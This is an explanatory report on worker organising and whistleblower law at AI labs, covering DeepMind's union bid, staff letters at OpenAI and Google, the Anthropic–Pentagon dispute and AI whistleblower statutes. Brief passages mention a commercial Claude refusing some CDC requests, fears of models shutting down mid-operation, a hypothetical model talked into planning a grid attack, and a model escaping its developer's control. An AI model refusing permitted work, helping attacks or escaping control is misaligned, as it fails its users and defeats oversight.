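The unions could also lose the ballot. Workers at Rockstar Games rejected a union recognition deal in late November, days after the company released Grand Theft Auto VI (Kerr, 2026, *Rockstar workers vote against union recognition deal*). If the two unions lost at DeepMind, they could not apply again for the same group of workers for three years. They can still avoid this by withdrawing before the CAC accepts their application.

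### Could bargaining reach military contracts?

The statute largely supports DeepMind's reported position that staff could not negotiate over contracts or technologies. An employer only has to bargain over "pay, hours and holidays" unless it agrees to more.

For other purposes, UK law defines collective bargaining much more broadly, to include the allocation of work, the duties of employment and discipline. A right to refuse projects would fit this definition well. But the *Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992* expressly excludes the broader definition from statutory recognition.

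The leading case on what the three words cover is the Court of Appeal's *British Airline Pilots Association v Jet2.Com Ltd* (2017). The airline Jet2 had to recognize its pilots' union in 2010. The union later proposed detailed rules for drawing up pilots' rosters, including a joint committee to monitor them. Jet2 refused to discuss most of the proposal. It argued that it had to negotiate only over "core" terms, and only over proposals that would give individual pilots rights under their contracts.

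The High Court agreed with Jet2, but the Court of Appeal ruled for the union on most points. Lord Justice Underhill held that the question was whether a proposal related to pay, hours or holidays, though the link might sometimes be "too remote or indirect". The joint committee qualified because it would give pilots a say in how the airline set their hours.

The ruling leaves DeepMind's organizers with some room, but not much:

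- A ban on military customers would almost certainly fall outside the duty to bargain. The contracts bring in money that helps pay salaries, but the same is true of everything Google sells.
- An ethics body looks a little like the pilots' committee, but the pilots' committee was negotiable because it dealt with hours. A body that reviews contracts or research does not.
- A right to refuse projects mostly concerns duties, which the statute leaves out. But the unions could propose that nobody who declines military work should lose salary or a bonus as a result. The Court of Appeal gave performance-related pay as an example of how pay can depend on an evaluation, so a rule about that evaluation arguably relates to pay.

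No court appears to have decided whether a union can use pay to protect conscientious refusal in this way. Even if it can, Google would have to negotiate but would not have to agree. Lord Justice Underhill made the same point in response to Jet2's fear that bargaining over rosters would take away the flexibility it needed to run an airline.

If the CAC imposed its usual bargaining method, Google would have to discuss the union's proposals every year, and could not change contractual pay, hours or holidays without first discussing the change with the union. A court could order Google to follow the method, but could not award damages. The union could request information it needed for bargaining, but only on subjects for which Google had recognized it, so it could not use that right to see the Pentagon agreement.

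Google can agree to bargain over anything lawful. The minister who introduced the three-subject rule in 1999 called it "a minimalist selection" and expected both sides to find it restrictive and agree on something better. The unions could therefore seek to include ethics, but Google has little reason to widen the talks unless refusing would harm it. In an earlier campaign, Unite the Union's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK* also sought bargaining only over "Pay, Hours & Holidays".

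### Striking over a right to refuse

Unions could strike over more subjects than statutory recognition requires an employer to negotiate. UK law protects a strike if it is mainly about one of the subjects in the broader definition, including duties and the allocation of work. The DeepMind unions might therefore lawfully strike for a right to refuse projects, even though Google had no duty to negotiate over that right.

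In a similar case in 1977, a union at the BBC threatened to block the broadcast of the FA Cup final to South Africa in protest at apartheid. In *BBC v Hearn*, the Court of Appeal ordered it not to, because the dispute was not about employment. But Lord Denning, the senior judge, suggested that the result might have been different if the union had first asked for a contract term letting staff refuse to work on broadcasts to South Africa.

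In *Universe Tankships* (1982), Lord Cross, a House of Lords judge, warned that a union could not turn an unrelated dispute into an employment dispute just by demanding a contract term. On that view, a strike to make Google abandon the Pentagon deal would be very risky. A strike over whether a named group of engineers must personally work on military projects would be safer, because it concerns what their employer can order them to do.

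### Two American comparisons

In the United States, Google employees formed the Alphabet Workers Union in 2021. Anyone who works for Alphabet, Google's parent company, can join, including contractors, and members can campaign and support one another. But the union has never won an election covering Google's own employees generally, and Alphabet doesn't recognize it, so the company can ignore its proposals. To get an election, the union would first need signatures from 30 percent of a proposed unit, whereas a British union can apply for recognition with 10 percent as members.

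The union has done better with contractors, negotiating agreements for some who work on Google products, though these efforts can also fail. In 2023, a group of YouTube Music contractors in Texas, whose direct employer was the outsourcing company Cognizant, voted 41 to 0 to join the union. The NLRB ruled that Google was also their employer and had to bargain. Google refused so that it could challenge the ruling in court, and the workers lost their jobs in early 2024 when Cognizant's contract ended.

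ZeniMax, a video game company that Microsoft owns, shows what a recognized union can get. Microsoft promised in 2022 not to oppose organizing at its games businesses, and it recognized a union of about 300 ZeniMax quality testers in January 2023. The union and Microsoft agreed on AI terms that December, and union members ratified a full contract in June 2025.

The contract commits ZeniMax to using AI in ways that support workers and don't harm them. The company must notify the union when AI may affect its members' work, and must bargain over the effects if asked. These terms build on Microsoft's published AI principles, but unlike the principles, they bind the company.

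The ZeniMax testers work for a company that uses AI to make games, and their contract covers how AI affects their jobs. It doesn't limit which AI systems Microsoft builds or who can buy them, so it is closer to the newsroom and hospital agreements than to what DeepMind's organizers want. It gives those organizers a precedent for job protection but not for refusing military customers.

American law would help more than British law with one of the DeepMind demands, because a recognized US union could probably insist on bargaining over discipline for refusing an assignment. But AI researchers in the United States have no recognized union. KQED's *Tech Workers Have Long Resisted Unions* (2026) reports that AI and the federal immigration agency ICE are giving Silicon Valley's workers new reasons to organize.

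DeepMind's organizers hope that staff at OpenAI's and Anthropic's UK offices will copy their approach. One organizer told Steinhorn that some Anthropic employees were becoming interested in organizing, especially over corporate governance, but this account is secondhand.

### How much leverage do researchers have?

The best argument that DeepMind's staff could win more than the law guarantees is that Google would struggle to replace them. According to Steinhorn, DeepMind has avoided layoffs for years and its human resources team worries about researchers leaving. The technology also changes so fast that new recruits could be learning systems already out of date. Sofia Liguori, the engineer who resigned in October, argues that AI models need constant maintenance and that their developers "cannot afford strikes".

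These claims come from union supporters, and nobody has tested them with a strike. Researchers with scarce skills can get high pay, but it is less clear that they can change company policy. People who can easily move to a rival need a union less, and those who own company stock lose money if a strike hurts the business. A union would give researchers a threat they can use more than once, because they could return to work after a strike and then threaten another, whereas they can resign only once.

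Google could also move work to its AI staff in California, who are outside the London unit and could keep Gemini running during a strike. Liguori imagined a joint strike by the people behind Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT, which would be much more powerful but would need unions at several companies and in more than one country.

AI systems now do a growing share of the research and engineering at leading developers, which makes researchers' leverage harder to judge. Agents are likely to be most useful for routine tasks such as monitoring training runs and fixing known faults, so they weaken the argument about maintenance in particular. But if each researcher directs many agents, losing an experienced researcher could do more harm for a while. DeepMind's organizers want to unionize now, before companies can claim that automation has made researchers replaceable.

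Recognition would give them some protection if that happened, since UK employers must consult a recognized union before making 20 or more people redundant at one site within 90 days. The 2026 actors' agreement has a stronger term, which stops studios from using some digital replicas during a strike. DeepMind's unions could ask Google for a similar promise not to use AI agents to do strikers' work, but Google would not have to discuss it unless an arbitrator or court read "pay, hours and holidays" very broadly.

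## Open letters and threats to leave at AI labs

Staff at the frontier labs, which develop the most capable AI models, have mostly made their demands in open letters. These letters are not binding, so their effect depends on what the signatories can threaten and who else wants the same thing. The most successful one came from OpenAI's staff in November 2023, and it helped defeat a check on the company's management.

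### The revolt at OpenAI

A nonprofit controlled OpenAI at the time. Its directors owed their duty to its mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits humanity, and they could dismiss the chief executive. On Friday, November 17, they dismissed Sam Altman for not being "consistently candid" with them, and gave almost no further detail.

By the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit and join Microsoft unless the directors resigned and brought Altman back, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted to dismiss Altman, signed it too. The other three directors still refused its demands.

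The threat was unusually credible because the employees could leave together. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and Salesforce were both trying to hire them, as Jones (2023) reported in *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent*. If the directors had refused and everyone who threatened to leave had done so, OpenAI would have had 23 employees left.

The three directors who had held out gave in late on Tuesday. Altman returned, and Sutskever, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley lost their board seats, according to Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*. The letter had asked every director to resign, but Adam D'Angelo kept a seat on the new three-member board. Microsoft got a non-voting observer, according to Fortune (2023).

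Investors were also pressing the directors to bring Altman back, and Microsoft had signaled that it would not object, according to South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. Many employees also had money at stake, since they had been about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Nobody knows whether the same letter would have worked if investors and the chief executive had opposed it.

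The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed more than 30,000 documents about the dismissal and found a breakdown in trust between Altman and the old board, according to OpenAI. It concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal" but also that the directors had acted in good faith and had not foreseen some of the instability. The directors could remove the chief executive without asking anyone, which was a stronger formal power than any contract clause or petition, but in practice they could use it only if the staff were willing to work for his successor. A future board that wanted to dismiss a popular chief executive over safety would face the same problem.

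### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024, 13 current and former lab employees published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. Eight had already left, and six signed anonymously. They argued that the labs had little obligation to disclose the serious risks they knew about, and that staff were among the few people who could hold the labs to account.

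They made four requests of all advanced AI companies. The table sets out what OpenAI and Anthropic did about each.

| Request | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| No contract terms that forbid criticism over risks, and no loss of earned pay or shares for it | Had begun releasing former staff from such terms in May, before the letter | Said in July that it had been removing such terms since June 1 and would not enforce old ones against safety concerns |
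| An anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body | Pointed to its existing anonymous hotline | Promised in October an anonymous internal channel for reporting breaches of its safety policy |
| A culture that lets staff raise risks openly while protecting trade secrets | Agreed that debate was crucial, without a specific commitment | Promised in October not to use contract terms that discourage staff from raising safety concerns publicly |
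| No retaliation against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other routes fail | No public commitment | No public commitment |

Google declined to comment at the time and does not appear to have answered the four requests publicly since.

The first request was easy for the labs to grant, because a ban on criticism hardly benefits a company once the public knows about it. The fourth would have let an employee decide when the company's secrecy should end. The labs had a fair reason to resist it, since an employee could misjudge a risk or publish something dangerous. The signatories had tried to meet this objection by agreeing that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process, once one existed.

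It is hard to credit the letter with even the first change, because OpenAI and Anthropic had both begun to act before it appeared, after press reports in May about OpenAI's exit agreements. The letter may have made it harder for them to leave the changes unfinished.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026, employees of rival labs sided with Anthropic's management in a dispute with a government customer. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The usage policy that applied to them allowed work such as analyzing foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see what the military did with Claude and had no technical way to enforce the policy, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

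In fall 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction on its use of Claude and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two, on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that surveillance law had not anticipated AI.

On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. Otherwise, he would label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused. On the day of the deadline, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do any business with the company. The formal supply chain risk designation followed on March 3.

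Under one of the two laws that Hegseth used, a supply chain risk is the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. The government had previously applied the label only to foreign companies. Anthropic challenged each designation in a separate court on March 9, and the two courts disagreed.

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27, holding that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its views. The Pentagon had argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. By the time of the ruling, it had largely abandoned this argument and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust a company that criticized it in the press. Lin also noted that a senior Pentagon official had emailed Amodei about the contract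 the day after the designation, writing, "I think we are very close here."

On September 25, an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's other designation of Anthropic by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, rejected the retaliation claim and took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

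A model's training can lead it to refuse a request without any action by its developer, so this worry does not depend on Anthropic having secret access. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. But Anthropic fixed that problem with the agency, and the Pentagon tests each version of Claude before using it.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree. Since 2018, the full court has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases.

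For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its contracts, but Lin's ruling blocks the much wider bans covering federal agencies and contractors' unrelated business. Even if Anthropic won completely, the Pentagon would not have to buy from it again, since both sides accept that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers. A developer that limits how a customer uses its model can lose that customer to a rival with fewer limits.

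### The joint letter

Some employees at Google and OpenAI asked their leaders to refuse the uses that Anthropic had refused. By February 26, the day before Hegseth's deadline, more than 160 people at Google and more than 40 at OpenAI had signed a letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided". They wrote that the Pentagon was trying to make each company afraid that another would give in, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand", as quoted in Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). The organizers verified the signatures but let people sign anonymously.

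More than 100 AI staff at Google wrote separately to Jeff Dean, then its chief scientist, asking for the same limits, according to The Decoder.

The signatories had identified a real problem, but a letter could solve only part of it, by showing each company that staff elsewhere felt the same way. It could not stop a company from signing a contract first and taking the business, even if every lab would have preferred a united refusal. A binding agreement among the labs might have prevented this, but competitors who jointly refuse a customer may violate antitrust law.

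Agreement from OpenAI's chief executive did not help either. On February 27, Sam Altman said that OpenAI shared Anthropic's red lines, according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026). OpenAI reached its own deal with the Pentagon the same day, hours after the government moved against Anthropic.

*Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the letter had grown to nearly 900 signatures by March 10. But most people signed after OpenAI had made its choice, and Google accepted similar terms in April.

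Hours after Anthropic sued, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Dean, also filed an amicus brief, a submission by people who are not parties to a case. They filed another in the Washington appeal on March 13. They argued that punishing a leading American AI company would damage the country's competitiveness. They signed in their personal capacities, which let them support a rival without committing their employers.

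A chief executive can leave a letter unanswered, while a judge has to decide the case but does not have to address an outsider's argument. About a dozen groups filed briefs for Anthropic in the Washington court, including former military officers and 149 former judges. There is no public evidence that the employees' brief affected either ruling.

### How OpenAI's contract changed

OpenAI said its deal had more safeguards than any earlier agreement for classified AI. It published extracts from the contract and, on March 2, new terms on surveillance. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) contains both versions.

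| Subject | First version | After March 2 |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | "All lawful purposes" | Unchanged |
| Surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of private information, consistent with existing law | Also no intentional domestic surveillance, including with personal data bought commercially |
| Military intelligence agencies such as the NSA | No express exclusion in the published extracts | Need a separate agreement |
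| Autonomous weapons | The model may not direct them independently where law or policy requires human control | Unchanged |

The first version banned only "unconstrained" monitoring, and only so far as existing law already banned it. Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage* pointed out that military intelligence agencies already buy phone location and browsing data without a warrant, which the ban might not have prevented. Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, conceded that the company could not protect against an agency buying commercial data sets.

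The new wording addresses such purchases directly, and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI called it a significant improvement on the surveillance issue. But because it uses the words "intentionally" and "deliberate", an agency could still buy a large data set that includes many Americans to look for foreign suspects, and argue that it had not deliberately monitored the Americans. Bullock also noted that the revision did nothing about autonomous weapons.

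OpenAI relies partly on technical controls. It provides the model only through the cloud, runs its own safety filters and involves security-cleared staff, so it should be able to notice some misuse that Anthropic could not have seen. OpenAI says it could end the contract if the Pentagon breaks the terms. Its employees have no right to enforce those terms, though those with clearances may be the first to see a breach.

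The controls could also conflict with the permission for all lawful purposes. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law expert quoted by Transformer, asked which clause prevails if a safety filter blocks a lawful use, and the published extracts do not settle this. OpenAI staff and outside analysts wanted independent lawyers to review the whole contract and share their analysis with concerned employees (Nolan, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*).

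The revision is puzzling because talks with Anthropic had reportedly broken down over this kind of commercial data. Transformer, citing *The New York Times*, reported that the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to allow analysis of bulk data such as Americans' locations and web browsing. Three days later, the Pentagon accepted OpenAI's clause on the subject. Either it gave OpenAI something it had denied Anthropic, or it considered the clause too weak to interfere with its plans. The Pentagon's friendly email to Amodei on March 4 gives some support to the first explanation, since it suggests officials were willing to be flexible on wording once the public confrontation was over.

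### Staff, customers and the revision

Altman told employees that OpenAI "shouldn't have rushed" the deal and that it had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". By then the company was under pressure from both employees and users. Many employees had signed the joint letter, and the research scientist Aidan McLaughlin posted that the deal was not "worth it". Claude reached the top of Apple's App Store for the first time, and users on X and Reddit promoted a "delete ChatGPT" campaign, as Slashdot's *OpenAI Amends Pentagon Deal As Sam Altman Admits It Looks 'Sloppy'* recounts.

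Some of the best-known protests probably came too late to affect the revision. A group called Quit GPT planned its demonstration outside OpenAI's headquarters for March 3, the day after the new terms appeared, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *OpenAI revising Pentagon contract; CEO Altman admits 'sloppy' deal*. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over the deal, saying that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorization deserved more deliberation. She probably resigned after the revision, since Nolan's March 3 account of the backlash does not mention her resignation but the March 10 account does.

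The size of the customer backlash is also unclear. An App Store ranking is based on downloads, so it doesn't show how many people are abandoning a rival app, and ChatGPT had more than 900 million users. OpenAI may have been more worried about losing researchers, business customers or its reputation. The public evidence isn't enough to tell these motives apart.

### Why some demands succeeded

| | OpenAI staff, 2023 | "Right to Warn", 2024 | Joint letter, 2026 | Objections to OpenAI's deal, 2026 |
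|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 97 percent of staff | 13 people | About 200 at the deadline, 900 later | Unknown number of staff and customers |
| Collective threat to leave | Yes, for jobs at Microsoft | No | No | None known |
| Powerful allies | Altman and investors | None inside the labs' management | Anthropic's management | Customers and legal critics |
| Cost of agreeing | The directors' seats | Low, except for the fourth request | Military business, and possible government retaliation | Low once the Pentagon accepted the wording |
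| Result | Mostly granted: Altman returned and three of the four directors left | Granted in part | Not granted | Granted in part |

Employees have collectively threatened to resign only once. That threat got the fullest result, but the employees had powerful allies and needed somewhere they could all go. Researchers who object to military contracts have fewer places to go together, because several leading developers now accept such work. Anthropic could hire some of them, but members of a large group would have to find jobs there one by one.

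Support from managers helps only if they are willing to make sacrifices for it. Altman publicly endorsed Anthropic's limits but still signed the "all lawful purposes" clause. Dean backed the limits in court while holding one of Google's most senior research posts, and Google signed anyway.

What a demand would cost the lab fits the results better than the number of signatures does. Labs gave up contract terms that had become embarrassing, and OpenAI tightened language on surveillance that it said it had never intended to permit. Neither OpenAI nor Google refused the Pentagon's business. Each stood to lose an agreement worth up to $200 million, and Anthropic's example suggested that refusing could cost much more. Anthropic told the appeals court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

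Three directors gave up their own seats after the 2023 letter, but refusing would have meant losing the company they were supposed to oversee. A threat to leave works by making refusal more damaging, and the signatories of the 2026 letter had not said what they would do if their employers refused.

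## Whistleblower protection

An open letter needs many signatures to put pressure on a company, but a single employee can take what they know to a regulator or a journalist. Whistleblower laws forbid employers to punish people for doing this. These laws protect only some workers, and only for certain kinds of reports made to certain people, and they exclude much of what worries AI staff.

### Dangers that break no law

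Federal law protects private-sector whistleblowers only when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as fraud against shareholders. A separate federal law protects people who report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but it covers only government employees (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). State laws mostly protect reports of illegal acts, though New York's is an exception. California's general statute, the most important one for staff at the frontier labs, protects employees who tell a manager or a government agency about something they reasonably believe is illegal.

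*Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) gives an example of what such a law can miss. A company's own tests show that users can get around a new model's safeguards and have it carry out cyberattacks costing tens of millions of dollars. Under pressure to keep up with its rivals, the company adds protections that its staff consider easy to bypass, misrepresents the test results and releases the model. It then fires an employee who reported the results to the government in confidence. As of mid-2025, it was doubtful that this employee had any legal claim, because the company had not clearly broken a law.

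A law that protected every disclosure would let a disgruntled employee give valuable technical secrets to a competitor and claim it was a warning. Bullock and Arnold therefore favor protecting employees who warn officials or managers of danger, but not those who warn the press.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Even a worker with a good legal claim may keep quiet if speaking could cost them their savings. In May 2024, news broke that OpenAI was pressing departing staff to sign agreements not to criticize the company. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. The ban had no end date and covered even criticism based on public facts.

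Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI that spring, refused to sign, which put nearly $2 million at risk. After the press coverage, OpenAI apologized and promised not to enforce the terms. Sam Altman said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Kokotajlo later signed the "Right to Warn" letter.

OpenAI did not need to sue anyone for the agreements to work. Bullock and Arnold think a court might have refused to enforce them against a genuine whistleblower, but a departing employee would have had to bet on that. The stakes are high because much of researchers' pay is equity. Engineers at Anthropic report median pay of about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 percent of it (roughly $245,000 to $317,000) in equity, according to Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. While a lab is private, its staff can usually sell their shares only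 in sales that the company arranges, so it has leverage over them even after the equity vests.

In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, that OpenAI's agreements illegally discouraged staff from talking to regulators. The SEC does not appear to have announced any action. Its Rule 21F-17 makes it illegal to impose an agreement that impedes reporting to the SEC, even if the company never enforces it. In fiscal year 2024 the agency brought a record number of cases under the rule, including one that ended in an $18 million penalty. But the rule protects communication with the SEC about violations of securities law, so it does little for a researcher worried about a dangerous model.

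### DeepMind's lifelong clause

OpenAI's promise applied only to OpenAI. Google DeepMind's UK employment contracts had a non-disparagement clause barring staff for life from criticizing the company. The clause became public because Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who resigned in October 2026 over Google's military contracts, broke it by speaking to the press and published the contract. According to her own research, no other frontier lab has such a restrictive clause.

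Liguori told Breese that she had always been prepared for Google to fire her, but that the risk of "being sued by Google is different". Much of what she disclosed was about how Google handled dissent. A senior manager refused to let her team discuss Project Nimbus, the Israeli cloud contract, at a meeting. When she posted links to news articles about it in internal channels, Google removed those containing the word "genocide" under a policy against aggressive language.

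Her colleagues then checked their own contracts and found similar clauses. Dozens joined an internal discussion, and some compared the clause to George Orwell's *1984*. One told *The Washington Post* that even if the clause was unenforceable, its purpose was "to basically intimidate people" (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*).

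Google responded within about two weeks of Liguori's resignation. An executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticized it after leaving. Google also dropped the post-employment restriction for new hires but left existing contracts unchanged, according to International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). Employees wanted the clause removed from those contracts too, rather than having to rely on a statement, Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) reports. They had good reason to ask, since Google had already withdrawn its public pledge on weapons. By December 1, Google was considering amending the older contracts, according to Steinhorn.

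British law already limited what the clause could do. Under the Employment Rights Act 1996, a contract cannot stop a worker from making a protected disclosure, which includes information about a danger to health or safety even if nobody has broken the law. This protection is broader than that of California's general statute. But the Act covers disclosures to the press only under strict conditions, and it covers information rather than opinion. An employee who says that Google should not work for armies is mostly expressing an opinion, so the clause was probably most effective against the kind of criticism Liguori wanted to make.

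Publicity loosened the restriction on speech, as it had at OpenAI in 2024, but it did not change the conduct the employee objected to. Google has kept its military contracts.

### Three sets of rules

California and the European Union now have whistleblower rules that apply specifically to AI, and the US Senate has a bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792). California's law is SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. The EU's AI Act relies on an older directive that protects whistleblowers in many industries.

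| | SB 53 (California) | EU rules | S. 1792 (US bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | In force for breaches of the AI Act since August 2026 | Not law when last reported, in August 2026 |
| Whom does it protect? | Employees, but only some of them for reports of danger | Employees, contractors, suppliers' staff and others who learn of a breach through work | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
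| What can they report? | Violations of law, and "catastrophic" risks | Actual or likely breaches of the AI Act and many other EU laws | Violations of federal law on AI, serious dangers, and weak security against theft of models |
| To whom? | Attorney general, federal authorities, managers | Employer, national authorities, the EU's AI Office, and sometimes the public | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers |
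| What can a punished worker win? | Damages, a court order, legal fees | Full compensation, under each country's own law | Reinstatement, double back pay, compensation, legal costs |

### Who and what SB 53 covers

Any employee in California can report a violation of SB 53 itself. This is useful because the largest developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and may not make materially misleading statements about it. An employee who knows that the company is ignoring its framework can therefore report a violation of law.

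Reports of danger are different, because a company can create a danger without breaking any rule. SB 53 protects these reports only when they come from "covered employees", meaning staff whose job is to assess or deal with the risk of serious incidents, such as an injury caused by loss of control over a model. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, from LawAI, the research institute where Bullock works, points out that this definition could cover a few members of the safety team or a large part of the company, including everyone who works on information security. A court may have to decide how broadly it applies.

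The danger must also come from a catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident has to fit one of three descriptions in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025):

- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
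- The model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it.
- The model escapes the control of its developer or user.

The thresholds are hard for an employee to apply, since nobody can say with confidence whether a flaw in a new model would injure 40 people or 60. LawAI worries that this uncertainty will deter people from reporting. The second description also excludes human-directed attacks of any size.

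Developers with revenue above $500 million must also run an anonymous internal channel for covered employees, and must update the person who made a report every month and the company's directors every quarter. Some labs had already set up or promised such a channel, but SB 53 makes one compulsory. Oddly, employees may use the channel in good faith, but the ban on retaliation protects them only if they also had reasonable cause to believe what they reported. Someone who made an honest mistake based on weak evidence would have no claim under SB 53 if the company identified and punished them.

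SB 53 bans contracts that would stop covered employees from making these reports. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their punishment, the employer has to prove that it would have acted anyway. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which is 0.002 percent of the revenue of the smallest company that has to run a reporting channel, so the main deterrent is the threat of a lawsuit by the employee.

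### How the EU rules work

Since August 2, 2026, the EU Whistleblower Directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act. Each member state implements the directive through its own law, so details differ from country to country. The directive protects people who had reasonable grounds to believe the information they reported was true, and an employer that later punishes them has to prove that the punishment had nothing to do with the report. It also covers relatives and colleagues who could suffer retaliation, which SB 53 does not. LawAI thinks this omission matters in the San Francisco Bay Area, where spouses often both work in AI.

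A whistleblower can report internally or go straight to the authorities. The AI Office, the EU body that supervises developers of general-purpose models, has its own reporting channel. If the authorities don't take appropriate action within the time limit, normally three months, the whistleblower can go public and remain protected. They can also go public immediately if they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public. No contract can waive these rights.

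The directive protects reports of breaches but not reports of dangers that break no rule, so its protection depends heavily on what the AI Act requires. The Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. Ignoring a known dangerous flaw may therefore be a breach, although this would have broken no rule a few years ago.

The directive's effect for people outside the EU is less clear. Most staff of the American labs work in the United States, and a French or Irish court may be unable to help a researcher fired in San Francisco. DeepMind's London staff also work outside the EU.

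### The Senate bill

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792) on May 15, 2025, with two other Republicans and three Democrats (U.S. Congress, 2025). The Senate referred it to its labor committee. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced a companion bill in the House.

S. 1792 protects reports that a company has failed to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security. The danger does not have to threaten a minimum number of deaths. The bill also protects reports of security weaknesses that could let a foreign country steal a model.

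A worker would have to show that the report was a contributing factor in the punishment, which is easier than showing that it was the main reason. A worker who won could get their job back, double their lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. They would have six years from the retaliation to bring a claim, or three years from learning the key facts if that is later, up to a limit of ten years.

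S. 1792 also bars forced arbitration of these claims, so an arbitration clause signed before the dispute would not stop a whistleblower from going to court. Many American employers require new staff to agree to take any future dispute to a private arbitrator instead of a court. The union arbitrations at Politico and elsewhere worked in the employees' favor because a union had negotiated the terms, helped choose the arbitrator and could publish the result. But an individual employee usually has to accept the company's terms to get the job, and the hearing can keep the allegations out of public view.

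In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the defense bill that Congress passes every year. Sayidali and colleagues called this the proposal's best chance of a vote. In late August it was still only a proposal, as was the Great American AI Act, a broader bipartisan draft with its own whistleblower protections.

### A contractor reports a failed safety test

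Suppose a large California developer hires a contractor for $60,000 to test a new model for three months. The contractor finds that a user can talk the model into planning and running an attack on a regional power grid that could cause $2 billion in damage. The developer releases the model anyway and states in its published safety report that the model passed. After one month the contractor reports all this to the state attorney general, and the developer cancels the contract.

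SB 53 would probably not help a contractor who had worked for a developer for three months, because it protects only employees. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that early drafts also covered contractors, board members and corporate officers, and that contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry. The California Legislature's analysis lists the removal of contractors among the final changes. A contractor who had worked full-time for one developer for years might persuade a court that they were an employee, but three months is a weak basis for that claim.

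An employee who did the same test would have a claim because the developer's false safety report violates the law. The danger alone would not be enough. The damage is well over $1 billion, but a human directs the attack, so the risk is not "catastrophic" under SB 53. If the developer had released the model and published the test result honestly, the employee might have had no protection.

The EU rules would protect the contractor if they worked in Paris, for example, and reported to the AI Office. They would need reasonable grounds to believe the developer had breached its duties under the AI Act, and the failed test and the false report together should be enough. Canceling a contract early counts as retaliation under the directive.

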